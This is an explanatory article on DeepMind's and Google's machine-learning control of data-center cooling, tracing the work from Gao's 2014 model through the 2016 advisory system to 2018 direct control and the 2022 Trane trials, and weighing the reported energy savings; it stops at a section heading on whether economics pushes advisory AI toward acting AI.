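# DeepMind's data-center cooling AI: from advice to direct control

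## How data centers are cooled, and how the 2016 system gave advice

In July 2016, Google and DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier, announced that machine learning had cut the energy needed to cool a Google data center by up to 40%. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, which human operators checked and applied. By August 2018, a successor was applying its own settings while the operators supervised, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

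### From the servers to the outside air

Almost all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, which the building has to remove as fast as the servers produce it. Fans pull cool air through the racks, where it heats up. Google's *Cooling the cloud* explains that the company contains the hot air in enclosures nicknamed "Hot Huts" to keep it from mixing with the cool air on the server floor.

Water carries the heat the rest of the way, since it holds more heat than air. The hot air passes over coils of chilled water, which cool it before it returns to the servers. Pumps move the warmed water to a cooling plant, where a heat exchanger transfers the heat to a separate water loop that runs to the cooling towers. Inside a tower, the water trickles down while a fan draws air through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest.

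How cold a tower can make the water depends on the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach in that day's air. In cool, dry weather the towers can handle the whole load. When the wet-bulb temperature is too close to the warm water's temperature, the plant also needs chillers (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). Chillers are large refrigeration machines whose compressors use a good deal of electricity to move heat from the chilled water into the tower loop.

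Engineers measure a data center's energy efficiency with two ratios. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the energy went into computing. The PUE overhead is the PUE minus 1, which is the energy used for everything else per unit used for computing. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives the company's latest twelve-month PUE as 1.09 and the industry average as 1.56, so the overheads are 0.09 and 0.56.

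The other ratio, kW/ton, covers only the cooling system. It is the power the system draws for each ton of cooling it delivers, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. A lower ratio is better. The *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* from NREL, a US government energy laboratory, lists 1.1 kW/ton as standard, 0.8 as good and 0.6 as better. At 0.6, a plant uses about 0.17 kW of electricity for every kilowatt of heat it removes.

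### Why fixed rules miss the best settings

Operators run a cooling plant through setpoints, which are target values that equipment works to hold, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. Hand-written rules normally decide which machines run and at what setpoints, an approach called rule-based control. Luo and colleagues note that engineers base these rules on past experience and basic physics. The plants were automated this way long before DeepMind arrived, but the rules seldom find the cheapest way to keep the servers cool.

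Part of the difficulty is the number of possible combinations of settings. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Jim Gao, the Google engineer who began the machine-learning work, gives the simplified example of ten machines with ten possible settings each, which can run in ten billion different combinations. A real plant has more machines and more settings, and nobody can try every combination while the servers are in use.

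The machines also respond nonlinearly to their settings. The power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at half speed draws about an eighth of the power. Two tower fans at half speed can move as much air as one at full speed for roughly a quarter of the electricity. But chillers lose efficiency when they run far below capacity. A setting that saves power in one machine may also make another use more. Letting the towers return warmer water saves fan power, but chillers run more efficiently when the tower water is cold. The best tower setpoint therefore depends on whether the chillers are on, which depends on the weather and the servers' workload.

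Evans and Gao add that engineers cannot write a rule for every operating scenario, and that a model tuned for one data center may not suit another because each has its own architecture. Equipment also changes with age as pipes corrode and heat exchangers foul, but the control code, by Gao's account, can go years without an update. Designers therefore leave a margin. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* describes the usual result as over-cooling, where a plant makes colder air than the servers need because its fixed settings have to cover the worst case.

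### Gao's 2014 model

Gao was a mechanical engineer who helped design and run Google's data centers. He took an online machine-learning course in 2013 and began experimenting with the plants' sensor records in his "20 percent" time, the hours Google let employees spend on work outside their job descriptions. Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centers, made the project public in *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014). Gao's paper, *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, describes the technical work. Google's average PUE had fallen from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, but progress was slowing as the well-known improvements ran out.

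The model was a neural network with 19 inputs and one output, the PUE. Two inputs measured the computing load and six described the outside air, including its wet-bulb temperature, humidity and wind. The other eleven described how many of the plant's pumps, towers and chillers were running, how fast the pumps turned, and what the main temperature setpoints were. Many of these were totals or averages that Gao had computed from individual sensors.

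Between input and output lay five hidden layers of 50 nodes each. Every node takes a weighted sum z of the values in the layer before it and passes on g(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Stacking such layers lets a network represent interactions that nobody has specified in advance. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this cost as small as possible:

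J(θ) = (1/2m) [ Σ (predicted PUE − actual PUE)² + λ Σ θ² ]

Here m is the number of training examples. The second sum penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit noise in the data. Gao set λ to 0.001.

Gao had 184,435 samples taken at five-minute intervals, or about two years of operation, and used 70% of them for training. On the test data, the network's mean absolute error was 0.004. Kava described this as "99.6 percent accurate", which is correct for a PUE near 1.1 but slightly overstates the model's performance. Cooling can only change the overhead, the part of PUE above 1, and an error of 0.004 is 4% of an overhead of 0.10. Gao had also shuffled the samples before dividing them, so most test samples had a neighbor from five minutes earlier or later in the training set. This made the test easier than predicting PUE for a season absent from the training data.

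A model like this only predicts PUE, so an analyst has to run it many times to choose a setting. The analyst holds the server load and the weather at their present values, varies one setting, and plots the predicted PUE. The lowest point on the curve marks the setting to try. Gao's paper shows such curves for nine of the 19 inputs. Extra chillers raised the PUE sharply, while extra cooling towers lowered it, as one would expect from the cube law for fans.

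He also checked the model's predictions against measurements from the plant. The model predicted that raising the temperature of the water going to the server floor by 3°F would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google ran a site that way for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half of data at the lower temperature, matching for server load and wet-bulb conditions. The drop appeared when the towers were working alone, but not when the chillers were on, because by then the towers were already at full capacity. Another time, electrical work forced the company to move about 40% of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days. The team used simulations and the local staff's experience to pick a new configuration, which lowered PUE by about 0.02 compared with the old one.

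These gains are modest, and people made every decision. Gao also acknowledged that the model's accuracy may fall where data are sparse, so analysts and operators had to use their own judgment about its predictions. This matters because the records came from plants running under the old rules, and the most valuable savings lie in combinations those rules had seldom or never produced.

### The 2016 advisory system

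In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Gao had watched the match, and he emailed DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to propose treating a data center as another game, with PUE as the score. Within weeks a DeepMind team was working with him at Google's headquarters.

The team started with historical readings of temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints from thousands of sensors. They used these to train an ensemble of neural networks, meaning several networks trained on the same task, to predict average future PUE. Predicting future PUE matters because a change of setting can go on affecting energy use well after someone makes it. Unlike Gao's single network, an ensemble also gives a sign of how reliable a prediction is. If its networks agree, the prediction probably rests on plenty of similar data, and the more they disagree, the closer it is to a guess.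 Evans and Gao do not explain how the 2016 system used such disagreement, but Suleyman said that the system estimated the confidence that a suggested action would help.

Recommendations based only on predicted PUE could be unsafe, because cooling less saves energy and a search for the lowest PUE will tend toward no cooling unless it is constrained. The team therefore trained two more ensembles to predict the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour. They used these to simulate the actions recommended using the PUE model and rule out any that would breach an operating limit. Gao recalls that the engineers already had these limits in place, covering such things as temperatures, minimum pump speeds and how quickly a chiller could switch on or off.

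The remaining recommendations went to human operators. In the pilot, which covered a couple of data centers, operators checked their email for new recommendations about every 15 minutes, reviewed them, and entered the settings by hand. Gamble and Gao likewise describe the operators as "vetting and implementing" the actions. Neither announcement records how often operators rejected a recommendation.

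Suleyman described the inputs in more detail in a 2016 conference talk, which *DeepMind AI*, an article in the trade magazine The Energyst, reported. He divided the data into state data, which are the sensor and meter readings that describe what the plant is doing, and action data, such as the setpoints and the number of towers and chillers running. The team condensed about 1,200 state variables to about 120. Gao had done the same on a smaller scale when he replaced individual pump readings with an average.

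Soon afterwards, Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* quoted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the system "controls about 120 variables", including fans and windows. In Suleyman's account, however, the 120 variables described the plant's state, and in 2016 the operators still controlled the equipment.

In the design that Evans and Gao described, networks learned from past records to predict the results of possible actions, and the system recommended the actions with the best predictions. In that respect it was a larger and more careful version of what Gao had been doing in 2014, except that the system now compared settings automatically. Suleyman compared the method with DeepMind's work on Atari games and Go. That comparison can mislead, because the game programs used a more complex method called reinforcement learning,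 in which a program tries actions and learns from the results which ones earn the most reward over time.

### What the operators learned

Google's engineers doubted that the system would work, and some of its early advice did not reassure them. Gao remembers reviewing the recommendations with plant operators at a site in Iowa and concluding that the system had learned the wrong thing. They tried the settings anyway, and energy use fell. Gao told this story years later as head of Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial plants, so he has a commercial interest in it. In his account, vetting the advice did not stop the operators from applying settings they believed to be inefficient, presumably because they could see that trying them was safe.

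One of the three surprises Suleyman listed was that running more equipment, with the load spread thinly across it, saved energy. Gamble and Gao also say that operators learned this practice from the system. The cube law explains why it works for fans, and for pumps if each one slows down when more are running. It is less clear that the practice works for chillers, because extra chillers sharply raised the PUE in Gao's 2014 curves.

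Surprisingly, the system also advised sending less water through the chillers, where many engineers had believed in concentrating flow. This lowered the energy use of the plant as a whole. Suleyman did not explain why, but reduced pumping is probably part of the reason, since Gao had found that the energy pumps use also rises with the cube of their speed. Finally, Suleyman said that shifting load between parts of the cooling system as computing demand and temperature changed let the plant adapt faster.

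The physics behind this knowledge was familiar. NREL's guide recommends using oversized towers with slow fans and running spare pumps at reduced speed as ordinary good design, and Gao had argued for sharing the load among towers in his own paper two years before. But the operators lacked a way to tell how far to apply such principles in their particular plant, on a particular afternoon, with a dozen other settings changing at the same time.

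## How direct control worked from 2018, and why operators wanted it

### The operators' request

According to Google, the operators who used the system asked for it to be automated. Gamble and Gao write that applying its advice took too much effort and supervision. The operators wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without entering the settings by hand.

Gao said in a 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital that the operators were tired of watching their email for instructions and "had better things to do." A plant could receive 96 messages a day, one every 15 minutes.

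Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data center operator, gave another reason in remarks that MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reprinted from the news site ZDNet. He said automation allowed "more granular actions at greater frequency, while making fewer mistakes." Entering changes by hand therefore had drawbacks besides the labor. People who have to type in every change will probably make fewer and larger ones, so the plant follows the weather and the servers' workload less closely. They will also sometimes type the wrong number. These accounts all come from people who worked on the project, and none gives the number of hours involved.

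Joe Kava told MIT Technology Review, in *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), that managers trusted the advisory system and had few concerns about giving an AI more control. It was less clear that the technology would work, since Gao and his colleagues knew of nobody who had run heavy industrial equipment from the cloud. Gao recalls standing in a 90-megawatt data center when a DeepMind engineer submitted a code change from a laptop and a chiller the size of a bus started up beside them.

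### The five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, the system collected a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Neural networks in Google's cloud used this data to predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature. The system dropped combinations that had low-confidence predictions or would break a safety limit, then picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sent those settings to the data center, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.

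Much of this resembles the advisory system, which also predicted the results of possible actions and ruled out unsafe ones. The main change was in the last step, where software replaced the person reading the email. The system could now make 288 decisions a day, or one every five minutes, so it usually had a chance to correct a poor choice five minutes later, using new readings.

Fuenffinger was struck that the system learned in winter to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

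### Eight safeguards and a narrower range

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two of them apply before a setting reaches the equipment. Uncertainty estimation removes any action in which the system has low confidence. Two-layer verification checks the chosen action against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against the local controller's limits at the site. The local check should still work if the cloud software has a bug, but both checks can only enforce limits that somebody has thought to write down.

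While the system runs, continuous monitoring checks for breaches of the safety limits. The cloud software and the plant also stay in constant communication. Gamble and Gao do not explain why, but this presumably lets the plant notice a lost connection instead of waiting for instructions that never arrive.

The other four mechanisms are for leaving AI control. If the system breaches a limit, the plant automatically falls back to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes to the equipment. The old rule-based control remains available as a backup. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the system's. Kava's managers could see how confident the system was about each change it proposed, which gave them some basis for stepping in.

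These last protections work because the plant's existing controller could keep the servers cool if the AI were switched off, though it would use somewhat more energy.

Google also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The lost savings may have been large, since Gao guesses that data centers had only ever been run in about 0.00001% of the possible ways. Even within the narrower range, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months.

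### The method in detail

Google's announcement gave no equations, network sizes or numerical limits. Electronics Cooling (2018), a trade publication, noted that much of the company's data was unpublished. The fullest account of the method came four years later, when Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane described a system for cooling commercial buildings. They say its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centers. They tested it on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic, so the numbers below describe those cooling plants, not Google's.

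The networks took 62 inputs. Fifty were sensor readings, which the team had selected from 176. The other twelve were the settings under consideration, including the water temperature for each of three chillers, the temperature of the tower water, and the number of towers and pumps running.

From these inputs, the networks made 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were for readings that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures. The networks predicted the highest or lowest value each reading would reach during that period, because a short spike can break a limit even when the average is within it.

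The ensemble had ten networks with the same design. Each started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order. The system used the average of their predictions as its forecast and the standard deviation as its measure of uncertainty.

To find an action, the software first generated candidates. Even a coarse grid, with four values for each continuous setting, gave about 10 million combinations. The software built them up one setting at a time and discarded any that broke one of 59 limits on the settings themselves, which left around 100,000. It sampled mostly values close to the current ones, with a few further away, to allow both fine adjustments and larger moves. All of this had to finish within a minute.

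The system then applied two rules to the remaining candidates. For a reading with an upper limit u, it discarded an action if

μ_c + ασ_c > u

where μ_c is the predicted value of the reading, σ_c is its uncertainty, and α is a multiplier that sets how cautious the system is. From the actions that passed, it normally chose the one with the lowest value of

μ_E + ασ_E

where μ_E and σ_E are the predicted energy use and its uncertainty. Luo and colleagues set α to 1.

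Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that the water must stay at or below 70°F and the system is comparing three actions:

| Action | Predicted power | Predicted temperature | Temperature plus uncertainty | Power plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 ± 20 kW | 68 ± 1°F | 69°F | 920 kW |
| B | 850 ± 30 kW | 69.5 ± 1°F | 70.5°F | 880 kW |
| C | 880 ± 60 kW | 67 ± 1°F | 68°F | 940 kW |

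B has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is below the limit. But adding the uncertainty raises that temperature to 70.5°F, which is over the limit, so the system discards B. C has a lower predicted power than A, but the networks' predictions for C vary more. With the uncertainty added, A comes to 920 kW and C to 940 kW, so the system chooses A.

A multiplier of 1 is only moderately cautious. If the networks' disagreement matched their real errors, and those errors followed a bell curve, an action that only just satisfied the rule would break the limit about one time in six. This is one reason to keep monitoring the plant after the system acts.

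About 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day, the system explored instead. It still discarded actions that failed the safety rule, but it subtracted the uncertainty from the predicted energy use, which favored actions that might turn out better than expected. It then picked an action at random, with better odds for lower scores. In the example, C would score 820 and A 880, so C would be the likelier choice. Exploration used some extra energy when the guess was wrong, but the result gave the networks new information.

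The team retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far, and later left out the records from the old controller. A month of operation produced only about 10,000 examples. With so little data, a network could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the building's load while ignoring the settings, which would make it useless for choosing between them. The engineers therefore wrote tests based on what they knew about the plant. For example, switching from two chillers to one at low load should reduce the predicted energy use. They preferred models that passed these tests, even if their prediction error was higher.

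The team still used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

Writing down the limits was also harder than the team expected. Building managers could recognize a bad situation, but they had never needed to list every such situation in mathematical form. Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left no permitted action, so the old controller took over. At other times, the team found the old controller doing things that the AI's limits prohibited, and worked with Trane to relax those limits. Whenever AI control shut down, a person at Trane had to flip a switch to turn it back on.

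### What differed at Google's sites

Luo and colleagues write that demand for cooling in a commercial building can change quickly as people come and go, whereas in a Google data center it is fairly stable. They add that their system controlled more of the plant than the data-center system did, including the number of chillers and pumps running, and so had to stay within many more limits. Gao's story about the bus-sized chiller shows that Google could start a chiller from the cloud, but the data-center system apparently did not choose how many to run.

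Google had far more training data, or at least counted it differently. A chart in Gamble and Gao's announcement shows training examples rising from roughly 12 million in September 2017 to more than 80 million in July 2018. One plant sampled every five minutes produces only about 105,000 snapshots a year, so Google's "examples" must have been something other than five-minute snapshots of one plant.

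The treatment of uncertainty may have differed too. Gamble and Gao say their system eliminated low-confidence actions. The 2022 rule only penalizes uncertainty about energy use, so a very uncertain action can still be chosen if its predicted savings are large enough. Gamble and Gao also do not mention exploration, and deliberately trying uncertain actions would be hard to reconcile with their statement that the system implemented only high-confidence ones.

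### Google's separate work on the server floor

Google researchers tested another cooling controller at around the same time, which is easy to confuse with DeepMind's. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for the server floor, where dozens of air-handling units blow air through coils of chilled water. The system controlled the units' fan speeds and the valves that let water into the coils. The researchers call this complementary to DeepMind's work, which dealt with the plant that supplies the chilled water.

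Lazic and colleagues also used a linear model rather than neural networks. It predicted each temperature and air pressure from a weighted sum of recent readings and settings nearby. Every 30 seconds, the controller used the latest readings to plan a new sequence of changes and carried out only the first.

The model needed only three hours of data, collected while the software made small random changes to the fans and valves within a safe range. A second model, trained on a week of ordinary records, led to running costs about 7% higher under comparable conditions, because the existing controllers had rarely used unusual settings. In short tests, the best version of the new controller cost about 9% less to run than the existing ones. That figure covers only the fans and water on the server floor, and the researchers say measuring the savings precisely would take longer experiments.

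### Was it reinforcement learning?

The MIT Technology Review article described the 2018 system as reinforcement learning. Electronics Cooling did too, but it drew on that article, so it adds little independent evidence. Gao also uses the term, and the subject line of his 2016 email to Suleyman was "Reinforcement learning plus data centers equals awesome?"

Gamble and Gao's announcement does not use the term "reinforcement learning". It describes software that predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best one within certain limits. That could equally be model-predictive control, an established engineering method that uses a model of a plant to plan control actions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but declines to count Google's data centers until a public primary source shows that they used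 it.

Luo and colleagues come close to providing that source. They worked for the companies that built the data-center system, they call their own algorithm reinforcement learning, and they say they based it on the earlier work. But the word "similar" does not establish which parts the two systems shared, and neither Gamble nor Gao was an author of the 2022 paper. Rawat knows the paper well and describes it as building on "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling." He seems to be asking for stronger proof, rather than suggesting that Google used something else.

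The label is also less precise than the dispute suggests. Lazic and colleagues use "model-predictive control" in their title but call the same system "model-based reinforcement learning" in the text. Gao thinks the two fields arrived at much the same idea under different names.

A more useful test is whether the system learned from the results of its own actions. The 2022 version clearly did, since each day's control produced data that changed the next day's choices. Gamble and Gao report that their system improved with more data, and their chart shows the data growing while it was in control, so it probably learned in the same way. Calling it reinforcement learning is therefore reasonable, though the comparison with AlphaGo is still too generous. AlphaGo could play millions of practice games against itself, while Luo and colleagues' system had to learn from a real plant in five-minute steps.

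There is weaker evidence that the 2016 advisory system used a technique like the one DeepMind developed for Atari games. TWIML's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage* relays a Bloomberg report that Hassabis had suggested it did, but the design that Evans and Gao described learned only from past records.

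## How much energy it saved, and Suleyman's case for it as a public benefit

Google's headline figures for its cooling AI were a 40% cut in cooling energy for the advisory system and an improvement of about 30% for direct control. When DeepMind, Google and Trane tried a similar algorithm on commercial buildings, they saved 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The three projects measured different quantities against different baselines, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the technology became less effective as it spread.

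### The 2016 on-off test

Evans and Gao tested the advisory system at a live data center by turning its recommendations on and off. They published a chart of a day they described as typical. PUE drops sharply when the recommendations start, stays low while they continue, and rises as soon as they stop.

The chart is good evidence that the advice saved energy. The building and its equipment stayed the same throughout, and the weather could explain the pattern only if it happened to change whenever the engineers turned the advice on or off. Evans and Gao also report that the site reached its lowest PUE ever.

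The size of the saving is less certain. Evans and Gao do not say how many days they tested, how much the result varied, or in what season they tested, though the available savings depend on whether the chillers are on. The announcement also presents 40% both as the best result ("up to 40 percent") and as the usual one, which the system could "consistently" achieve.

### The 2018 comparison with past performance

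Gamble and Gao say direct control ran for months in "multiple" data centers. They compared the plants' kW/ton with a baseline from before AI control and found a 12% improvement at launch, which rose to around 30% nine months later.

No plant ran on the old rules at the same time for comparison. The weather, the servers' workload and the condition of the equipment may have differed between the baseline period and the months of AI control, and Gamble and Gao do not say whether they corrected for this. They also do not say whether the baseline includes the time when operators followed the advisory system's recommendations. If it does, the 30% came on top of the earlier savings.

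Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the system learning from more data. Their chart leaves room for another explanation, because its label describes the line as "trailing twelve-month" performance. Normally that means each point is an average over the previous year, so the early points would mostly cover months before direct control began. Suppose that the plants had run 12% better than the baseline for the year before launch, and then 35% better from the first day of direct control, with no further learning. After nine months, the twelve-month average would be

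(3 × 12% + 9 × 35%) / 12 ≈ 29%

which is about what the chart shows. The system may well have improved with experience, but a line like this would also rise if it had not.

### Alternating days in the Trane trials

Luo and colleagues ran a more careful test, in which the AI and Trane's rule-based controller alternated days running the plant at each of the two sites for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's score. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant spent in each group.

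The rule-based controller was a stronger baseline than usual because the team had tuned it while preparing the buildings for AI control. Luo and colleagues therefore expect the AI to save more at an average plant. The AI kept to the limits on temperatures and other readings about as often as the rule-based controller did, so the savings did not come from letting the buildings get too warm.

A chart for one site shows the savings growing during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model may have improved with more data, but they also mention software fixes during the trial and autumn weather that left more room for optimization. The AI did best on cool days with low loads. On hot days with high loads, the machines were already running near full capacity, which left the AI fewer choices. The trials took place between seasons, so the 9% and 13% savings are not full-year figures.

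| Project | Result | Comparison | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory system, 2016 | 40% less cooling energy | Same site with recommendations off | One day charted, at one site |
| Direct control, 2018 | About 30% lower kW/ton | Plants' own past performance | Nine months, at "multiple" sites |
| Trane trials | 9% and 13% less cooling-plant energy | Tuned rule-based control on alternate days | Three months at each of two sites |

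The choice of baseline can greatly change the percentage saved. If an AI cuts a plant's power use to 80 kW, the saving is 20% if the plant had been using 100 kW, but only 11% if engineers had already tuned it to use 90 kW. A mild climate or spare equipment can also let the software save more. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), a briefing for data-center operators, calls Google's 40% the industry's best-known benchmark but warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can save.

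The Trane results are the best evidence of how much extra energy this kind of software saves at a well-run plant. They cannot show that Google's figures were too high, because Google's plants were different and nobody has published an equally good test from those plants.

### What the "15%" meant

Evans and Gao wrote that the 40% cut in cooling energy amounted to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, which also includes electrical losses and other inefficiencies. Cooling must therefore have made up 37.5% (15/40) of the site's overhead.

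They did not give the site's PUE, but Google's 2013 fleet average of 1.12 can serve as an example. At that PUE, a building that uses 100 kWh for computing uses another 12 kWh for overhead, including 4.5 kWh for cooling. Cutting the cooling energy by 40% saves 1.8 kWh. The overhead falls by 15%, from 12 to 10.2 kWh, and the building's total energy use falls by 1.6%, from 112 to 110.2 kWh.

Many journalists reported the 15% as a cut in the data centers' total electricity use. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) put it at 15% of "overall energy usage" on the day of the announcement. ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* and the news site Climate Action made the same mistake. A cut that large would be impossible at a PUE of 1.12, because computing accounts for 89% of the electricity and eliminating all cooling and other overhead would save only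 11%.

The companies' own wording helped cause the confusion. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Data Center Knowledge, a Google statement described a 15% improvement in PUE, without the word "overhead". Taken literally, that would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 0.95, which is below the ideal of 1.0. The Energyst reported that Suleyman said the same in a talk, and Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017), in *DeepMind’s work in 2016*, called it a 15% improvement in "the buildings' energy efficiency". In another 2016 talk, according to notes by the events company RE•WORK, Suleyman correctly applied the 15% to "overall building overhead". Data Centre Magazine (2026) still gives 15% as the improvement in overall PUE.

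The most extreme version comes from Priestley (2018), in *Google uses DeepMind AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling*. He quotes Suleyman as projecting a 15% reduction in the energy used each year "by the entire data centre fleet." Priestley gives no source for the quotation, so it is unclear whether Suleyman misspoke or somebody misquoted him.

Hassabis was closer when he told Bloomberg that the system had cut the data centers' power use by "several percentage points". A 15% cut in overhead would save 3% of total power use at a site with a PUE of 1.25, and an older or less efficient site could have had a PUE that high.

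The difference also affects the financial claims. The Bloomberg story opened by saying that Google had just paid for part of its purchase of DeepMind, which cost more than $600 million. Google used about 4.4 million MWh of electricity in 2014, and the story put typical US prices at $25 to $40 per MWh. If all of that electricity had gone to data centers with a PUE of 1.12, a 1.6% saving would have been worth about $2 million to $3 million a year.

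### Suleyman's argument

In late 2016 Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, presented the cooling project at several conferences as an early example of what AI could do for the public. In one talk, reported by The Energyst, he began with the 800 million people who lacked clean water and the 800 million who were malnourished. He then turned to climate change, to which energy use contributes heavily, and to data centers, whose demand for power he expected to triple within a decade. The software had saved energy in some of the world's most efficient data centers, and he reasoned that it should save more elsewhere.

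Suleyman's argument depends on the method being general. He told ITPro that DeepMind's algorithms were "inherently general" and should therefore work well in many environments. He planned to deliver the public benefit commercially, by selling the method as a service to other data centers and to energy-intensive industries. Business Insider's *Alphabet's DeepMind just hinted at another huge commercial opportunity* (2016) reports him saying that half of DeepMind's applied staff worked on energy and half on healthcare.

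He was more cautious when questioned. According to RE•WORK, Sally Adee of New Scientist asked whether the savings would scale, and he said that this was unknown but was the intention. She also asked whether more complex systems carried a greater risk of catastrophe. He replied that humans were in the loop, and that such systems needed constraints and careful deployment.

Some of Suleyman's numbers were too high. Both accounts of his talks give data centers' share of the world's power or energy as 3%. UKTN (2025) cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate of at most 1.5% for data centers and another 1.5% for transmission networks, so he may have been using a figure that combined the two.

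The climate benefit at Google was also smaller than the electricity saving suggests, because the company was already buying renewable energy and aimed to run entirely on it. Evans and Gao pointed out that many other operators were not. Those operators also have more energy to save. At the industry's average PUE of 1.56, a 15% cut in overhead would reduce a data center's total energy use by 5.4%, over three times the saving at a PUE of 1.12. This is a good reason to spread the method beyond Google, as Suleyman wanted.

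Suleyman was still using the example years later. In *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview published when he joined the venture capital firm Greylock, he listed the project alongside DeepMind's work on detecting cancer and eye disease. He said AlphaGo's new strategies had made him ask how to use the same kind of training on real-world problems. By then he put the cooling saving at 30%, in line with the 2018 result.

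### What happened to the plans

Evans and Gao had promised a publication explaining how the system worked, so that other operators could benefit from it, but it seems never to have appeared. The nearest substitute is a paper that Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, published in 2022, six years after the promise. For the data-center system, they cited Gamble and Gao's blog post.

The rollout at Google is hard to trace. According to ITPro's 2016 article, the company had first tried the technology on 1% of its servers, had reached a double-digit percentage, and would extend it to all its data centers the following year. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao said that direct control was running in "multiple" data centers, but did not say how many others were still using the advisory version.

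Google's average PUE was 1.12 in 2013 and is now 1.09, so the company uses about 2.7% less energy for each unit of computing. That drop is large enough to include a 1.6% saving from AI across the whole fleet, but new buildings and better equipment could have produced the same change. Google saved 7.4% between 2008 and 2013 without machine learning.

The method reached other industries, though with more work than "inherently general" might suggest. Luo and colleagues used the same underlying algorithm at both Trane sites, which supports Suleyman's claim, and a checklist from the first site made cleaning the data much quicker at the second. But they also concluded that no off-the-shelf reinforcement-learning algorithm would work without significant changes, many of which required detailed knowledge of cooling plants. They wrote that the technology would have to need less engineering at each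 new building before it could have a large-scale impact. Gao's company, Phaidra, now sells the kind of service Suleyman had hoped DeepMind would offer.

At the Wired 2016 conference, Suleyman raised his most ambitious idea, extending the method to Britain's electricity grid. In March 2017 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was talking to National Grid, the company that ran the system. The trade site Current± relayed Hassabis's comment that it would be "amazing" to save 10% of the country's energy use through optimization alone. He saw no reason why a national grid could not be treated like a data center.

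However, Google owned the pumps and fans it wanted to adjust, whereas a grid operator does not control the machines in its customers' homes and factories. And 10% of a country's energy is a much bigger share than the AI had saved at Google, where the 40% saving applied only to cooling. In practice, DeepMind suggested something more limited. In *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid*, Walker quotes a spokesperson who said that machine learning might predict peaks in supply and demand, which would help the grid use more renewable power. The spokesperson added that the talks were at the "very earliest stages" and that nobody had discussed concrete proposals.

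Nothing public suggests that the talks led to a working system. National Grid later worked with another company, Emerald AI, on a rather different use of AI. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes a data center that cut its power use by 30% in about 30 seconds during a simulated emergency. Being able to do this makes it easier to connect data centers to a crowded grid, but the main benefit comes from changing when they use electricity rather than reducing how much they use.

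### The saving against rising demand

A saving of 1.6% is small compared with other changes in the industry. In 2016 Evans and Gao said that Google was getting about 3.5 times as much computing from the same energy as it had five years before. At that pace, ordinary efficiency improvements would match the AI's saving in less than a month.

Data centers' electricity use has also risen by 12% a year since 2017, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Growth at that rate would cancel a 1.6% saving in about seven weeks, and the 5.4% saving at an average data center in about six months. Fortune (2025) cites a forecast by the property consultancy Knight Frank that worldwide data-center capacity would increase by 46% in two years.

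The same growth means that a small percentage saves more electricity. The IEA's main projection, which Brookings also reports, is that data centers will use 945 TWh in 2030. Saving 1.6% of that would come to about 15 TWh a year, more than three times the electricity all of Google used in 2014.

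## Does the case show that economics turns advisory AI into AI that acts?

Some people hope to keep advanced AI safe by letting it only give advice. Others expect that plan to fail because users will find it cheaper or more effective to let the AI act. Google's switch from advice to direct control of its cooling looks like an example of what the second group expects.

### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

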